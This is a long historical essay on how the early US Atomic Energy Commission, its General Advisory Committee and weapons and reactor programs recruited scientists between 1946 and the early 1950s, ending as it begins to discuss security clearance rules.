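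The mathematician John von Neumann came from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. President Eisenhower appointed him with the support of Lewis Strauss, who had returned to the commission as chairman. Von Neumann had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and had sat on the General Advisory Committee since 1952. He told the senators considering his nomination that he was violently anti-communist and more militaristic than most people. The full-time rule required him to give up his many consulting jobs, but the Air Force and several senators wanted him to continue advising on missiles, and the government made an exception. He fell ill with cancer within months of taking office and died in February 1957, still a commissioner.

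Willard Libby, a chemist from the University of Chicago, is a useful comparison because he continued some of his research while he was a commissioner. He too had served on the GAC, and Eisenhower appointed him to the Commission in October 1954. He did research in his spare time at the Carnegie Institution's Geophysical Laboratory in Washington. After nearly five years, he left for a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1960 he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for radiocarbon dating, which he had developed before he joined the Commission. A scientist evidently gave up less by becoming a full-time commissioner if he had a laboratory nearby and had already done his best-known work.

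| Scientist | Field | Served as commissioner | Came from | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Bacher | Physics | Nov 1946–May 1949 | Cornell | Caltech |
| Henry Smyth | Physics | May 1949–Sept 1954 | Princeton | Princeton |
| Willard Libby | Chemistry | Oct 1954–June 1959 | Chicago | UCLA |
| John von Neumann | Mathematics | Mar 1955–Feb 1957 | Institute for Advanced Study | Died in office |
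| John H. Williams | Physics | Aug 1959–June 1960 | Minnesota | Minnesota |
| Glenn Seaborg | Chemistry | Mar 1961–Aug 1971 | Berkeley | Berkeley |
| Leland Haworth | Physics | Apr 1961–June 1963 | Brookhaven | National Science Foundation |

Unlike Bacher, Haworth had no half-built laboratory to leave behind when he became a commissioner. He had directed Brookhaven since 1948, so he had already spent more than twelve years administering other people's research when President Kennedy appointed him. After two years he left to head the National Science Foundation, another full-time government post, which suggests that he had no great wish to return to research. His deputy at Brookhaven, Gerald Tape, became a commissioner soon afterwards.

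### Was there a science seat?

Bacher told Terrall that the Commission had always had at least one scientist and sometimes two. This was nearly true. There were gaps of two or three weeks between Bacher and Smyth in May 1949, a few days between Smyth and Libby in 1954, and six weeks between Libby and Williams in the summer of 1959. After Williams resigned in June 1960, the Commission had no research scientist for eight months, until Seaborg became chairman. It did include Robert E. Wilson, a chemical engineer and retired oil executive (no relation to the Cornell physicist), during those months, so whether they count as a gap depends on whether he counts as a scientist.

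The Commission does not appear to have reserved a seat for a physicist. No physicist served between September 1954 and August 1959, although John von Neumann, a mathematician who had also worked in physics, could be counted as one for part of that period.

Keeping a scientist on the Commission was a custom that depended on each President's willingness to continue it. Truman's promise to Bacher didn't bind Eisenhower or Kennedy. The custom probably survived because recruiters could draw on a small group of people who already knew the program. Libby, von Neumann and Seaborg had all been part-time advisers on the General Advisory Committee (GAC). Haworth and Tape had worked with Bacher at the wartime radar laboratory at MIT, where Haworth took over most of Bacher's duties when Bacher left for Los Alamos.

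### Duty, influence and career cost

Smyth was the only physicist who stayed for at least five years, the length of a normal term. The first non-scientists didn't last much longer than the other physicists. Waymack left after two years, before Bacher did, and Lilienthal and Strauss had both gone by the spring of 1950. The physicists' short stays therefore aren't good evidence that they disliked the job. Having a university to return to made it easier for a physicist to leave, and may also have made it easier for him to accept the post, since he could think of it as a few years' leave.

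Bacher's choices allow a rare comparison between a job building weapons and one in oversight. At the end of the war, Groves wanted him to stay at Los Alamos, but Bacher refused because he wanted to return to academic work. A year later he still wanted to do academic work and had a new laboratory, but he went to Washington anyway. As far as he knew, the Commission would have had no physicist without him, whereas Los Alamos could find others.

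## The General Advisory Committee and why leading physicists joined it, 1947 to 1952

Bacher was the only physicist among the first commissioners, but the General Advisory Committee (GAC) had four when it started work in January 1947: J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, I. I. Rabi and Lee DuBridge. Their oversight role was advisory, though much of their advice was about how to build weapons and reactors.

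### How the nine came to be picked

President Truman appointed the members at the end of 1946. Hewlett and Duncan mention that he appointed Oppenheimer on the Commission's recommendation, and he probably chose the others the same way. Bacher helped choose the members, and the nine included wartime friends of his. He had worked under DuBridge at the Radiation Laboratory, the wartime radar laboratory at MIT. In April 1943 he and Rabi had gone together to the conference that opened Los Alamos, and he told Terrall that during his first summer there he spent about two hours a day talking with Oppenheimer. He also told Aaserud, rather uncertainly, that he, Oppenheimer and Rabi had helped advise the American delegation on international control of atomic energy.

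None of this proves that Bacher proposed them, because anyone looking for scientists with inside knowledge of the bomb program would have thought of Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant almost at once.

| Member | Field | Regular job in January 1947 | Wartime work |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. Robert Oppenheimer | Physics | Caltech | Directed Los Alamos |
| James Conant | Chemistry | President of Harvard | Helped run the bomb project from Washington |
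| Lee DuBridge | Physics | President of Caltech | Directed the Radiation Laboratory |
| Enrico Fermi | Physics | University of Chicago | Built the first reactor |
| I. I. Rabi | Physics | Columbia University | Helped lead the Radiation Laboratory |
| Hartley Rowe | Engineering | United Fruit Company | Ran a research division under Conant; advised Los Alamos |
| Glenn Seaborg | Chemistry | University of California, Berkeley | Led the team that discovered plutonium |
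| Cyril Smith | Metallurgy | University of Chicago | Worked on making bomb parts at Los Alamos |
| Hood Worthington | Engineering | Du Pont | Helped build the Hanford plants |

Oliver Buckley of the Bell Telephone Laboratories joined the committee later, although some lists include him among the original members. Hewlett and Duncan name all nine members in their account of the first meeting, and he is not one of them. The mistake may come from a public statement the committee issued in 1952, when Buckley was a member. His name comes first in the list of members at the end of the statement.

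When the meeting opened on Friday, 3 January, Oppenheimer and DuBridge were stranded by snow on their way east. Lilienthal handed out the Presidential commissions "with all the privileges and headaches appurtenant thereto". Conant nominated the absent Oppenheimer as chairman, and Rowe took the chair until Oppenheimer arrived on Saturday. By then Oppenheimer had time to do little more than learn what the others had done and set the date of the next meeting.

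### Thirty meetings in five and a half years

*A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) is the best short description of the committee's work. It records 30 scheduled meetings since January 1947, each lasting two or three days. With rare exceptions, every member attended every meeting.

That comes to between 11 and 16 days of meetings a year. The first year was busier, with 20 days of meetings, and after that the committee met about five times a year. Members also had to read the documents, and the subcommittees and panels met separately, in places as far apart as Princeton, Oak Ridge and Berkeley. An ordinary member perhaps spent 20 to 30 days a year on committee work, not counting travel. A member from California who took the train could spend more days traveling than in meetings.

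On the second day, Conant had proposed three subcommittees, for research and development, materials, and production. At a typical meeting, the full committee read papers, heard reports from people in the program, and usually discussed the harder questions with the commissioners in person. Oppenheimer then wrote to the chairman of the Commission with the committee's findings and advice. Most of these letters were highly classified. The members tried to reach unanimity and nearly always did.

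The General Advisory Committee's members decided against having a staff. They knew that the two other statutory committees, the Military Liaison Committee and the Joint Committee, used theirs extensively, and they could see that one would be useful, especially for finding out what had become of their advice. But they thought it would be inappropriate for part-time scientists to set themselves up as "an autonomous agency". They relied on the Commission for information and asked it to arrange any conversations they wanted with laboratory directors.

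The one exception was the part-time secretary, whose job was much harder to fit around a normal career. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Manley's Interview (1985)* describes the job from the secretary's own point of view. Manley, a physicist who had been at Los Alamos during the war, accepted an associate professorship at Washington University in St. Louis in 1946 and had taught there for one term when Oppenheimer recruited him. He resigned the professorship, joined the staff of Los Alamos, and commuted to Washington for about four years. He arrived a week or two before each meeting to learn what was worrying the Commission's divisions, and he always talked to the secretaries of important people because they told him more than almost anyone else. After the meeting he needed another week or two for the minutes, which he checked with Oppenheimer in Princeton, where Oppenheimer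 had moved to direct the Institute for Advanced Study. With five or six meetings a year, Manley must have spent three to six months of each year on the GAC.

Scientists could keep their professorships while serving on the committee, but Manley had to give up his to take the job of supporting its members. He remembered the job with great pleasure.

### What drew them

Several motives are plausible, and most members probably had more than one. DuBridge explained his decision to join to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1983, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lee DuBridge's Interview*. He had made that decision more than thirty-six years earlier, and memories of the committee's meetings conflict. DuBridge was sure there had been no tape recordings, while Manley said there were tapes of nearly all the meetings, so at least one of them misremembered.

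DuBridge said he had been curious. He had spent most of the war on radar, aware of the Manhattan Project but not closely involved in it, and people in his position were excited to get in and find out what was going on in physics and in weapons. Access to secret information can't have attracted Oppenheimer or Seaborg in quite the same way, since they had helped create the secrets. But they had returned to universities, and their knowledge would soon have gone out of date without continued access.

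He also felt highly honored to be chosen and said you could not help enjoying a group that included Fermi, Conant, Rabi, Seaborg and Oppenheimer. Manley felt much the same about them. Hewlett and Duncan write that Conant found many friends in the room on the first day and suggest that he could have imagined himself back at one of his wartime conferences, but this is their reconstruction and not something he said.

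What members did, and some of what they said, is good evidence that they wanted to protect research and the universities. DuBridge knew when he joined that the Commission would support Brookhaven and other research centers, which was part of what made the new agency exciting. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research*, a chapter of the Commission's official history, he and Rabi both sat on the board of the group of universities that sponsored Brookhaven. (Members whose institutions held Commission contracts had an obvious conflict of interest.) On the first afternoon, Seaborg described the practical difficulties he had met in running a laboratory and asked the Commission to declassify technical data promptly and exempt some laboratory employees from security clearance. This suggests that he arrived with a list of complaints from working scientists and thought the committee could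 help resolve them.

Members also had reason to expect influence. In *A Chemist in the White House*, Seaborg writes that the committee was very influential in advising the Commission on rebuilding Los Alamos, and that it met with Truman. He attended all but one of the 21 meetings during his term, so he evidently thought they were worth his time. But he wrote the book long afterwards, when he knew how things had turned out, so his account is weaker evidence of what he expected in December 1946.

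Conant and Oppenheimer both showed some preference for committees over individual advisers. In late 1950 William Golden, a financier who had been Lewis Strauss's assistant at the Commission, asked leading scientists whether the President should have a science adviser. *Oral History Interview with William T. Golden* (Johnson, 1992) draws on Golden's notes from the time. Conant preferred a committee to a single adviser. Oppenheimer at first opposed a single adviser because he doubted that any one man could know even the main directions of military research, but he later came around. Golden no longer remembered Conant as an opponent. After four years on the GAC, both men still thought well of advising by committee, though their views in 1950 don't show why they joined.

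Being able to keep their university posts probably mattered a great deal to the members, though none is on record here as saying so. DuBridge had only just become president of Caltech, and Conant had a university to run. Rabi is a particularly good example because he had already refused a full-time job in the program. Bacher told Terrall that when Oppenheimer asked Rabi to join Los Alamos in 1943, Rabi thought it was impossible for his family, since his children were of high-school age and Los Alamos had no high school. He also had a group to lead at the Radiation Laboratory. He wanted to help the project some other way, and the GAC allowed him to do that in peacetime.

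Part-time work also let GAC members hold several posts at once. On the Saturday afternoon of the first GAC meeting, Conant and Oppenheimer were due at the Pentagon for the first meeting of another new committee, chaired by Conant, which coordinated the armed services' interest in atomic energy. Hewlett and Duncan write that Oppenheimer, who had barely reached Washington, was asked there to recommend how to educate the military members. A commissioner could not have taken a second post like this. The GAC seems to bear out General Groves's view that eminent people would prefer part-time work, but its members also avoided Senate confirmation hearings and didn't have to answer for the program's decisions, so the part-time schedule may not have been the only attraction.

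A feeling of responsibility for the bomb is the motive with the least direct support. DuBridge said that the members all favored international control, and that Oppenheimer was terribly disappointed by how Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, had handled the talks at the United Nations. People who felt this way cared what became of the weapon. But DuBridge did not give responsibility for the bomb as his reason for joining, and it would be a mistake to attribute that motive to Oppenheimer or Fermi merely because it seems fitting.

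### Was the GAC more influential than the Commission?

Some accounts say that Richard Hewlett, the Commission's official historian, judged the GAC more influential in the early years than the Commission itself. *Atomic Shield*, which he wrote with Duncan, makes the more cautious claim that the Commission was bound to rely heavily on the committee, at least until the commissioners had learned their jobs and the general manager, Carroll Wilson, had assembled a staff.

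Even the stronger version is plausible for 1947. Confirmation hearings distracted the commissioners until March, and only Bacher had inside knowledge of the wartime program, whereas every member of the GAC had some connection with it. The Commission had also made little progress on policy for two new laboratories inherited from Groves (Brookhaven and one he had promised to General Electric), and it could now ask the GAC's members, who knew how laboratories worked.

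Manley gave an example of the committee's goals in his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Early on, probably at its first meeting, the committee agreed that the country should be able to produce a gram of neutrons a day. A gram of neutrons would make about 240 grams of plutonium if uranium-238 absorbed all of them. The same neutrons could instead make tritium for weapons or radioisotopes for medicine and research. The goal gave the Commission a definite production target without deciding in advance how to use the neutrons.

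The committee had less control over other matters. None of its members knew biology or medicine, and for a long time none knew much about mining or raw materials. The members proposed filling these gaps with panels of their own, but the Commission preferred separate advisory committees and set those up instead. The lack of anyone competent to judge what radiation did to people is also a reason not to treat the GAC as an early safety panel.

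The committee's role in reactor development is less clear. Manley thought it had at first recommended concentrating the work at Oak Ridge, which upset Walter Zinn, the director of the Argonne laboratory near Chicago. But according to the U.S. Department of Energy, the Commission suddenly decided at the end of 1947 to centralize all reactor development at Argonne. Either the commissioners rejected the committee's advice or Manley, who warned Sherwin that his memory of the details had faded, confused the two laboratories.

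Buckley and colleagues wrote that their procedures had often left them "rather remote from the realities" of decisions, even where technical arguments mattered most. In the first year or two they tended to raise questions they thought the Commission should be worrying about. Later they increasingly asked the Commission what its problems were, which they admitted had perhaps led them to put off some technical problems for too long. They may have been understating their influence to avoid offending the Commission, but the change they describe fits Hewlett and Duncan's account that the GAC mattered most while the Commission was new and short of people who understood the program. A scientist who wanted influence would have found the GAC very attractive in that early period, but anyone deciding whether to join in 1950 would have been considering a somewhat different job.

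In *The nuclear oracles*, Sylves (1987) studied the committee over its whole existence, to 1977. He worked mainly from declassified records of its meetings and traced how members were appointed, what careers they had, and how those careers had crossed. This approach is sensible for the GAC because many of its first nine members had overlapping careers. At least six had been closely associated with Los Alamos, two had led the Radiation Laboratory, and Rowe had worked under Conant. Shared careers can explain how the recruiters knew whom to ask and why members found each other congenial, but a study of people who served leaves out anyone who refused. Sylves was also close to his subject, since Anthony Tomei, whom Manley had hired as a stenographer and who was the committee's secretary for most of its existence, read every version of the manuscript. Sylves took sole responsibility for any criticism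 of the committee.

### The hydrogen bomb advice of October 1949

In September 1949 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Pressure grew at once for a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, and the Commission asked the GAC for its opinion. Eight of the nine members met in Washington at the end of October, while Seaborg was in Europe. They heard from the diplomat George Kennan, General Omar Bradley, and the physicists Hans Bethe and Robert Serber, among others.

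In his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, DuBridge said that Oppenheimer put the Commission's question to the committee and asked each member in turn for his view, without giving his own. Everyone opposed the crash program, for somewhat different reasons, and only then did Oppenheimer say he was glad they agreed. DuBridge told this story partly to answer Strauss's charge that Oppenheimer had hypnotized the others. He was Oppenheimer's friend, so there is reason for some caution about his account. His claim that the agreement was spontaneous is probably a little too strong, because Manley understood that Oppenheimer, Conant and Rabi had discussed the subject before the meeting.

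DuBridge's own objection was mostly technical. The committee had heard regular briefings on the Super, mainly from Edward Teller, and each one left him thinking the weapon was further away than before. The designs needed more and more tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that was hard to produce. At the Radiation Laboratory, DuBridge had learned not to start a large program until the theory was sound and only engineering problems remained. By that standard the Super wasn't ready, and he thought a crash program would raise false hopes. He also feared it would speed up the arms race, and wanted the government to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

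Others went further, including Conant, who objected on moral grounds. The members unanimously opposed the crash program but were divided over the weapon's future. Six of them, including Conant, Oppenheimer and DuBridge, signed a statement that the country should never produce it. Fermi and Rabi proposed in a separate statement inviting other nations to pledge not to develop it. In the same report, the members called for more production of fissionable material and more work on battlefield atomic weapons.

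Truman rejected the advice on 31 January 1950 and ordered the work to go ahead. The technical case against the Super changed about a year later, when Stanislaw Ulam and Teller found a much more promising design that used X-rays from a fission bomb to set off the fusion. DuBridge remembered hearing about it at a meeting in Princeton. The theory was a little beyond him, but Oppenheimer and Fermi understood it immediately and said it changed the situation. DuBridge thought that if they had known of the design in October 1949, their recommendation might well have been different, although some reluctance would have remained.

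### Who went on serving

The defeat does not seem to have made members unwilling to serve, which would probably have led to early resignations or many absences. Fermi and Seaborg left in August 1950, when their terms ended. Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge, who had all signed the stronger statement, stayed for two and a half years after the defeat and completed the full six-year term that the law allowed. The attendance that Buckley and colleagues reported in 1952 covers the periods both before and after the defeat.

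Members who stayed were not necessarily content. They might have remained out of duty, or because resigning would have looked like a public protest against the President. The new members are useful evidence because they accepted seats when they knew, or could easily have found out, that the President had overruled the committee's most important advice. By the time of the 1952 statement, they included Willard Libby, John von Neumann, Walter Whitman and Eger Murphree.

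New members took the three remaining places later that year. Physics Today's *Miscellany* (1952) reported that James Fisk, John Warner and Eugene Wigner would succeed Conant, DuBridge and Oppenheimer. Warner was president of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and Wigner was a physics professor at Princeton. Fisk, the Commission's former director of research, was now directing physical research at Bell and could return as an adviser without leaving that job.

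Rabi also stayed on, so by the end of 1952 he was the only original member still serving. It is less clear whether the three who left wanted another term, or whether Truman would have offered them one. Oppenheimer was by then making enemies in the Air Force, and his security hearing was less than two years away. DuBridge, at least, was still interested in advising. That autumn his colleagues on another government science committee asked him to become its chairman and decided the committee should be much more active.

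### Restraining the program or improving it

Most of the evidence from the early years suggests that members did not join the GAC to hold the weapons program back, though the events of October 1949 can give that impression. DuBridge knew when he joined that weapons work would continue, and he looked forward to hearing about it. Seaborg was proud of helping to rebuild Los Alamos. In their 1952 statement, the members listed the need for weapons tests and for an accessible proving ground among the wider questions on which they had advised.

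The committee's members also seem not to have used an opportunity to criticize military planning. DuBridge and Manley remembered that the armed forces based their requirements on how many bombs the Commission could make. DuBridge told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the members used to smile at the military's ability to find targets for however many bombs it expected to have. Manley could not recall any definite case in which the committee became involved in how the military would use the bombs.

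Committee members who opposed the Super did not necessarily oppose other nuclear weapons. DuBridge later led Project Vista, a Caltech study of how to defend Western Europe on the battlefield, and Oppenheimer took an active part. They thought small fission bombs might be useful against tanks and concentrations of troops. One can see this as restraint, since such bombs were far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb, but the two men were also helping the Army and the tactical air forces find new uses for nuclear weapons.

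Some members clearly wanted limits, and by 1949 most were willing to say that one weapon should never exist. But they had not organized the committee to enforce limits. Buckley and colleagues explained that they had no staff and no direct connections with the laboratories because their advice could be useful only so far as the Commission understood and accepted it. Members who had joined mainly to restrain the program would have had a strong reason to hire people who could check what the laboratories told them.

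## Recruiting for building jobs in the same years

When the General Advisory Committee (GAC) met in February 1947, its members wondered whether any outstanding scientist would agree to work at Los Alamos. They had just taken part-time seats advising the weapons program, but the Los Alamos jobs were full-time positions inside it. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's recruiters had similar worries about filling jobs in Washington and at the plants. That July the Commission told Congress that talented people would have to join the program even if they had to "set aside what they are now doing" for a time.

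### Operating directors and field managers

The Commission had little trouble finding a director of research. Carroll Wilson, the general manager, chose James Fisk, whom the GAC had recommended and who had been his roommate at MIT in the early 1930s. Fisk accepted on 15 January 1947, two weeks after the Commission took over the program. Hewlett and Duncan mention no refusals, though Fisk's friendship with Wilson may have made the offer harder to turn down. Fisk stayed for eighteen months and then left for Harvard.

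Fisk's job involved less building than his title suggests. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, he thought his first duty was to advise the general manager on science, and he did not want to run a large staff in Washington. He left much of the laboratories' administration to Walter Williams, the director of production, who was also running Oak Ridge until Wilson could find a manager for it.

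Finding managers for the Commission's five field offices took most of a year. By early June 1947 only one was at work, in New York. Several promising candidates had refused Oak Ridge, which was isolated and where the manager would also have to run a town. By July the recruiters had found good people for the remaining posts, but none would come for $14,000, the salary Congress had set for division directors. The Atomic Energy Act set no such limit for field managers. Wilson was reluctant to raise the matter with the Joint Committee again, but he got Senator Hickenlooper to agree to a higher offer and soon filled two of the posts.

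| Building post | Appointee | Came from | Appointed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of research | James Fisk | Bell Telephone Laboratories | January 1947 | None mentioned |
| Director of military application | James McCormack | Army General Staff | Early 1947 | Army would not release an earlier choice |
| Manager, Los Alamos area | Carroll Tyler | Navy (retired) | Spring 1947 | Personnel rules delayed his start until July |
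| Manager, Oak Ridge | John Franklin | Trans World Airlines | Summer 1947 | Several refusals; salary |
| Manager, Hanford | Carleton Shugg | Todd Shipyard Corporation | Summer 1947 | Salary; he needed persuading |
| Manager, Chicago | Alfonso Tammaro (acting) | Commission staff | Summer 1947 | No outstanding candidate |
| Director of engineering | Roger Warner | Commission staff | August 1947 | Months of searching |
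| Director of reactor development | Lawrence Hafstad | Research and Development Board | January 1949 | Long search in industry; he resisted at first |

The Commission eventually gave the engineering job to Warner, Wilson's principal recruiter, who had been looking for people to fill similar jobs.

Franklin and Shugg were vice-presidents of their companies, and both took government jobs instead of coming on loan. The Commission borrowed people mostly from elsewhere in the government. Richard Niehoff, who organized much of the early recruiting, was on loan from the State Department, and Army officers ran several sites until the civilian managers arrived. Businessmen were more willing to help for a few weeks. William Webster, a utilities executive, toured the field sites in the spring of 1947 and recommended Shugg, his classmate at the Naval Academy. Donald Carpenter, a vice-president of the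 Remington Arms Company, visited the sites for an industrial advisory group and wrote a critique of the Commission's organization. General Groves had expected part-time work to attract more eminent people to oversight, and it seems to have had the same effect in recruiting industrial managers.

The contractors were short of people too. When Williams visited Hanford in July 1947, General Electric had no more than 30 of the estimated 800 technical and advisory staff it needed for new construction there, and most of the positions on its organization chart were vacant.

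### The search for a reactor director

In August 1948 Wilson reorganized the agency and created a separate post for a director of reactor development. The GAC had told the commissioners in June that it despaired of progress on reactors without a reorganization. The new director would have authority over the Argonne laboratory near Chicago and General Electric's laboratory at Schenectady, so the job was more clearly a building job than Fisk's had been.

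Wilson looked for someone from industry. On 11 October he met a group in New York that included Crawford Greenewalt, the president of Du Pont, and executives from Monsanto, Standard Oil and Bell, and asked them for candidates. Greenewalt wrote to him afterwards that there weren't enough competent physicists and engineers to staff all the reactors the Commission was planning. By 17 December Wilson was complaining to Eger Murphree of Standard Oil that he had considered many people from industry, but few had both the qualifications and "the pioneering urge".

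Wilson, Fisk and two colleagues tried to recruit Lawrence Hafstad, a physicist who had directed research at the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University. He was now executive secretary of the Research and Development Board, which coordinated military research. He was tired of that job, but they couldn't persuade him to leave it for the Commission. Then Admiral Earle Mills of the Navy's Bureau of Ships, who wanted a nuclear submarine, heard about the vacancy. Hafstad already believed the country needed such a submarine. He became convinced that the post was important and accepted Wilson's offer of 12 January 1949. He stayed into the mid-1950s, several times as long as Fisk had.

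The post had been open for about five months, and Shugg had been doing part of the work as deputy general manager. He had accepted that job partly because a flood on the Columbia River had swept away his house at Hanford.

The state of the reactor program may explain some of the reluctance. It had no test site, and the laboratories were quarreling over who would build what. The safety panel under Edward Teller had also limited the power of any reactor at Argonne. Hewlett and Duncan write that reactor work had lost its appeal for Enrico Fermi by that autumn. He remembered when a few people could design a reactor, run it and do their own experiments with it, and he now saw mostly caution and regulations. If he was right, the peacetime jobs no longer offered the freedom that had helped draw physicists to building during the war.

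### Oak Ridge loses its director

Eugene Wigner, who had worked out many of the early principles of reactor design, was codirector of the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge when the Commission took over. In March 1947 Williams learned that scientists there were experimenting with a critical mass of uranium-235, enough to sustain a chain reaction, without written approval. Groves had required that approval since an accident in a similar experiment killed a scientist at Los Alamos. Wigner believed the rule had lapsed and that his experiment was nothing like the fatal one. Williams made him stop, and Wigner needed two weeks to get permission to continue.

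The dispute was about safety, but Wigner also saw it as interference by administrators who didn't understand the work. Many of his colleagues felt much the same about Monsanto, which had replaced the University of Chicago as the laboratory's contractor, and suspected it of trying to turn them into company men. By the summer, Monsanto had decided to withdraw and Wigner had decided to return to Princeton. In March 1948 the laboratory's next contractor, Union Carbide, still hadn't found a director.

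Wigner's later seat on the GAC doesn't show that he preferred advising to building, because it left him his chair at Princeton.

Other building jobs were easier to fill. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, Brookhaven quickly recruited talented scientists, many of whom were fed up with how large corporations treated basic research or discouraged by the decline of the government laboratories. Lyle Borst, who had worked at Clinton, was planning a research reactor there. A group of universities ran Brookhaven, which had no wartime production duties, and its reactor was meant for the physicists' own experiments.

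### What brought Los Alamos back

Most of the well-known scientists had left Los Alamos in 1945. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer as director, kept the laboratory going through 1946 without knowing whether the government would close it. Some GAC members thought he lacked the stature for the job and that most of the remaining scientists had only average ability. Oppenheimer suggested that exceptional scientists might find work on reactors more appealing than work on a hydrogen bomb. I. I. Rabi objected that this would spread the Commission's effort too thin, and the committee settled on strengthening the laboratory's weapons research.

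Living conditions were bad. When Carroll Tyler arrived as field manager in July 1947, about 7,000 people lived in the town, most of them in plywood huts, converted barracks, trailers and other temporary wartime buildings. The Army had just finished the first three hundred permanent homes. The town had few paved streets and almost no private telephones. The University of California employed about 1,200 people in the laboratory.

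Hewlett and Duncan write that morale was nevertheless good by then among the scientists, though not among the housewives. They date the improvement to April, when Oppenheimer and other GAC members came to discuss the weapons program. Bradbury's staff now had new designs to develop for tests in the Pacific, which Truman approved in June. They also had to learn how to produce the existing bomb reliably, because its makers had left few written instructions and nobody was sure the wartime methods would work again. Fewer people were leaving, and Bradbury was giving responsibility to relatively junior scientists.

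Morale recovered while most of the town was still living in temporary housing, so the clear task probably mattered more at first than better houses. Better housing may have mattered more later, for keeping families there. The effect of university management is harder to judge. The contrast with Clinton suggests that scientists preferred working for a university to working for a chemical company, and Fisk thought so too. But Clinton had also lost its sense of purpose, and the University of California had already been running Los Alamos during the bad months of 1946.

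Some leading physicists also worked at Los Alamos for short periods. Hans Bethe was there in the summer of 1947 and discussed the new weapon designs with Robert Bacher. But the permanent staff did most of the rebuilding. Bradbury, whom some GAC members had expected to be temporary, remained director until 1970.

### Recruiting for the hydrogen bomb

Edward Teller wanted to stay at Los Alamos after the war to work on the Super. He left in February 1946 because the project had too little support, according to *Edward Teller*, a biographical page from the Energy Department's scientific information office (OSTI). He joined the University of Chicago and returned to Los Alamos on leave in June 1949. After the Soviet atomic test that August, he began urging other physicists to join him.

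Teller most wanted to recruit Bethe, who considered the offer in the autumn of 1949 but declined after talking with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war fought with hydrogen bombs would leave behind. At about the same time, the GAC advised against a crash program. Truman's order of January 1950 settled the policy but brought in few senior people. In March, Teller appealed publicly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for physicists to return to weapons work.

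Kenneth Ford, who joined the project in 1950 at 24, explains the poor response in the National Security Archive's *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department*. Most American physicists older than Ford had contributed to the war effort, and he remembers that very few wanted to do "war work" again. Some felt they had done their part, some thought their teaching and research were more important, and some didn't want to work on a hydrogen bomb, which they considered either unimportant or odious.

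Only the last of these reasons was an objection to the bomb itself. A physicist who felt he had already served, or who wanted to get on with his research, would have had as much reason to refuse a seat on the Commission. But Ford was writing decades later about the motives of a whole profession, so we can't tell from his account how common each reason was.

John Wheeler of Princeton was an exception. He broke off an enjoyable and productive fellowship year in France to work on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos. In 1951 he moved his part of the work to Project Matterhorn, a new group at Princeton that people could join without moving to New Mexico. Ford and other young physicists did calculations for the bomb there.

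The Korean War, which began in June 1950, changed some minds. Bethe returned to weapons work as a consultant. Fermi, who had opposed the crash program, spent part of that summer at Los Alamos doing calculations for the Super, though he often went there in the summer anyway. Physicists who joined after Ulam and Teller's breakthrough early in 1951 were also joining a much more promising project than the one Bethe had turned down.

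Teller left Los Alamos in the autumn of 1951, after Bradbury put Marshall Holloway in charge of building the test device. He then helped start a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, which opened in September 1952. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley supplied much of the staff, many of them recent graduates, and the first director, Herbert York, was thirty. Los Alamos, Princeton and Livermore could all recruit able young people for the hydrogen bomb, but they had much more difficulty getting established physicists to give up their other work for it.

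### Building and oversight compared

The comparison so far is with commissioners and GAC members, who directed or advised the program, not with people who reviewed reactor safety.

Scientists refused full-time jobs in both oversight and building. By Bacher's account, senior scientists would not become commissioners in 1946. Candidates also refused jobs at Oak Ridge, and physicists turned Teller down. Few of the people who refused either kind of job are named, and nobody counted how many the recruiters approached, so the refusal rates can't be compared.

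What people gave up depended as much on their circumstances as on the kind of work. Bacher gave up a new laboratory to become a commissioner, and Wheeler gave up part of a fellowship to take a building job. Hafstad, already a full-time official in Washington, gave up much less to run reactor development but still needed some persuading.

Scientists in building jobs didn't consistently stay longer than those in oversight jobs, either. Fisk stayed eighteen months, while Bacher served two and a half years as a commissioner and Henry Smyth more than five. Bradbury and Hafstad stayed longer than most of the physicists on the Commission, but directors, unlike commissioners, didn't serve fixed terms. Scientists who left either kind of job usually went to universities. Fisk went to Harvard, Wigner to Princeton, Bacher to Caltech and Smyth back to Princeton. Universities seem to have competed with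 both kinds of government job for these men more than the two kinds of job competed with each other.

The General Advisory Committee (GAC) attracted a more distinguished group than any of the building jobs, but its members gave only a few weeks a year. The fairer comparison is with consultants such as Bethe and Fermi, who worked at Los Alamos for a summer and kept their professorships. On those terms, leading physicists were willing to build as well as advise.

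Location and secrecy also made full-time building jobs harder to accept. A GAC member could go home to Cambridge or New York after a meeting, while a weapons scientist had to live at Los Alamos. Both had to keep secrets, but the adviser could still publish his own research. Fermi complained in 1947 that scientists in the program had to write down even their ideas in basic science and have them declassified before discussing them with colleagues.

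Moral objections kept some people away from the hydrogen bomb, but they can't explain why it was hard to find a reactor director or a manager for Oak Ridge. The effect of war is harder to separate from the appeal of the work. War brought scientists to Los Alamos in 1943, and in 1950 it brought Bethe back to a kind of work he had refused a few months earlier. A physicist who returned for that reason may have cared more about the emergency than about building, and no comparable emergency drew him into oversight.

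## Loyalty investigations and clearance, 1947 to 1954

After 1946, with few exceptions, scientists who wanted to join the Commission or work on its secrets for a contractor had to wait while the FBI investigated their backgrounds. Scientists repeatedly warned that these investigations would drive able people away from government work. They may well have been right, but their warnings are much easier to find than scientists who cited clearance as their reason for turning down a post.

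### What section 10 required

In section 10(b)(5)(B) of the 1946 Act, the U.S. Congress set a stricter rule for the Commission than for its contractors. A contractor had to promise in writing not to let anyone see restricted data until the FBI had reported on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had decided that access would not endanger the country's defense or security. The Commission itself could not employ anyone, except in an emergency, until the FBI had investigated and reported, even if the job involved no restricted data.

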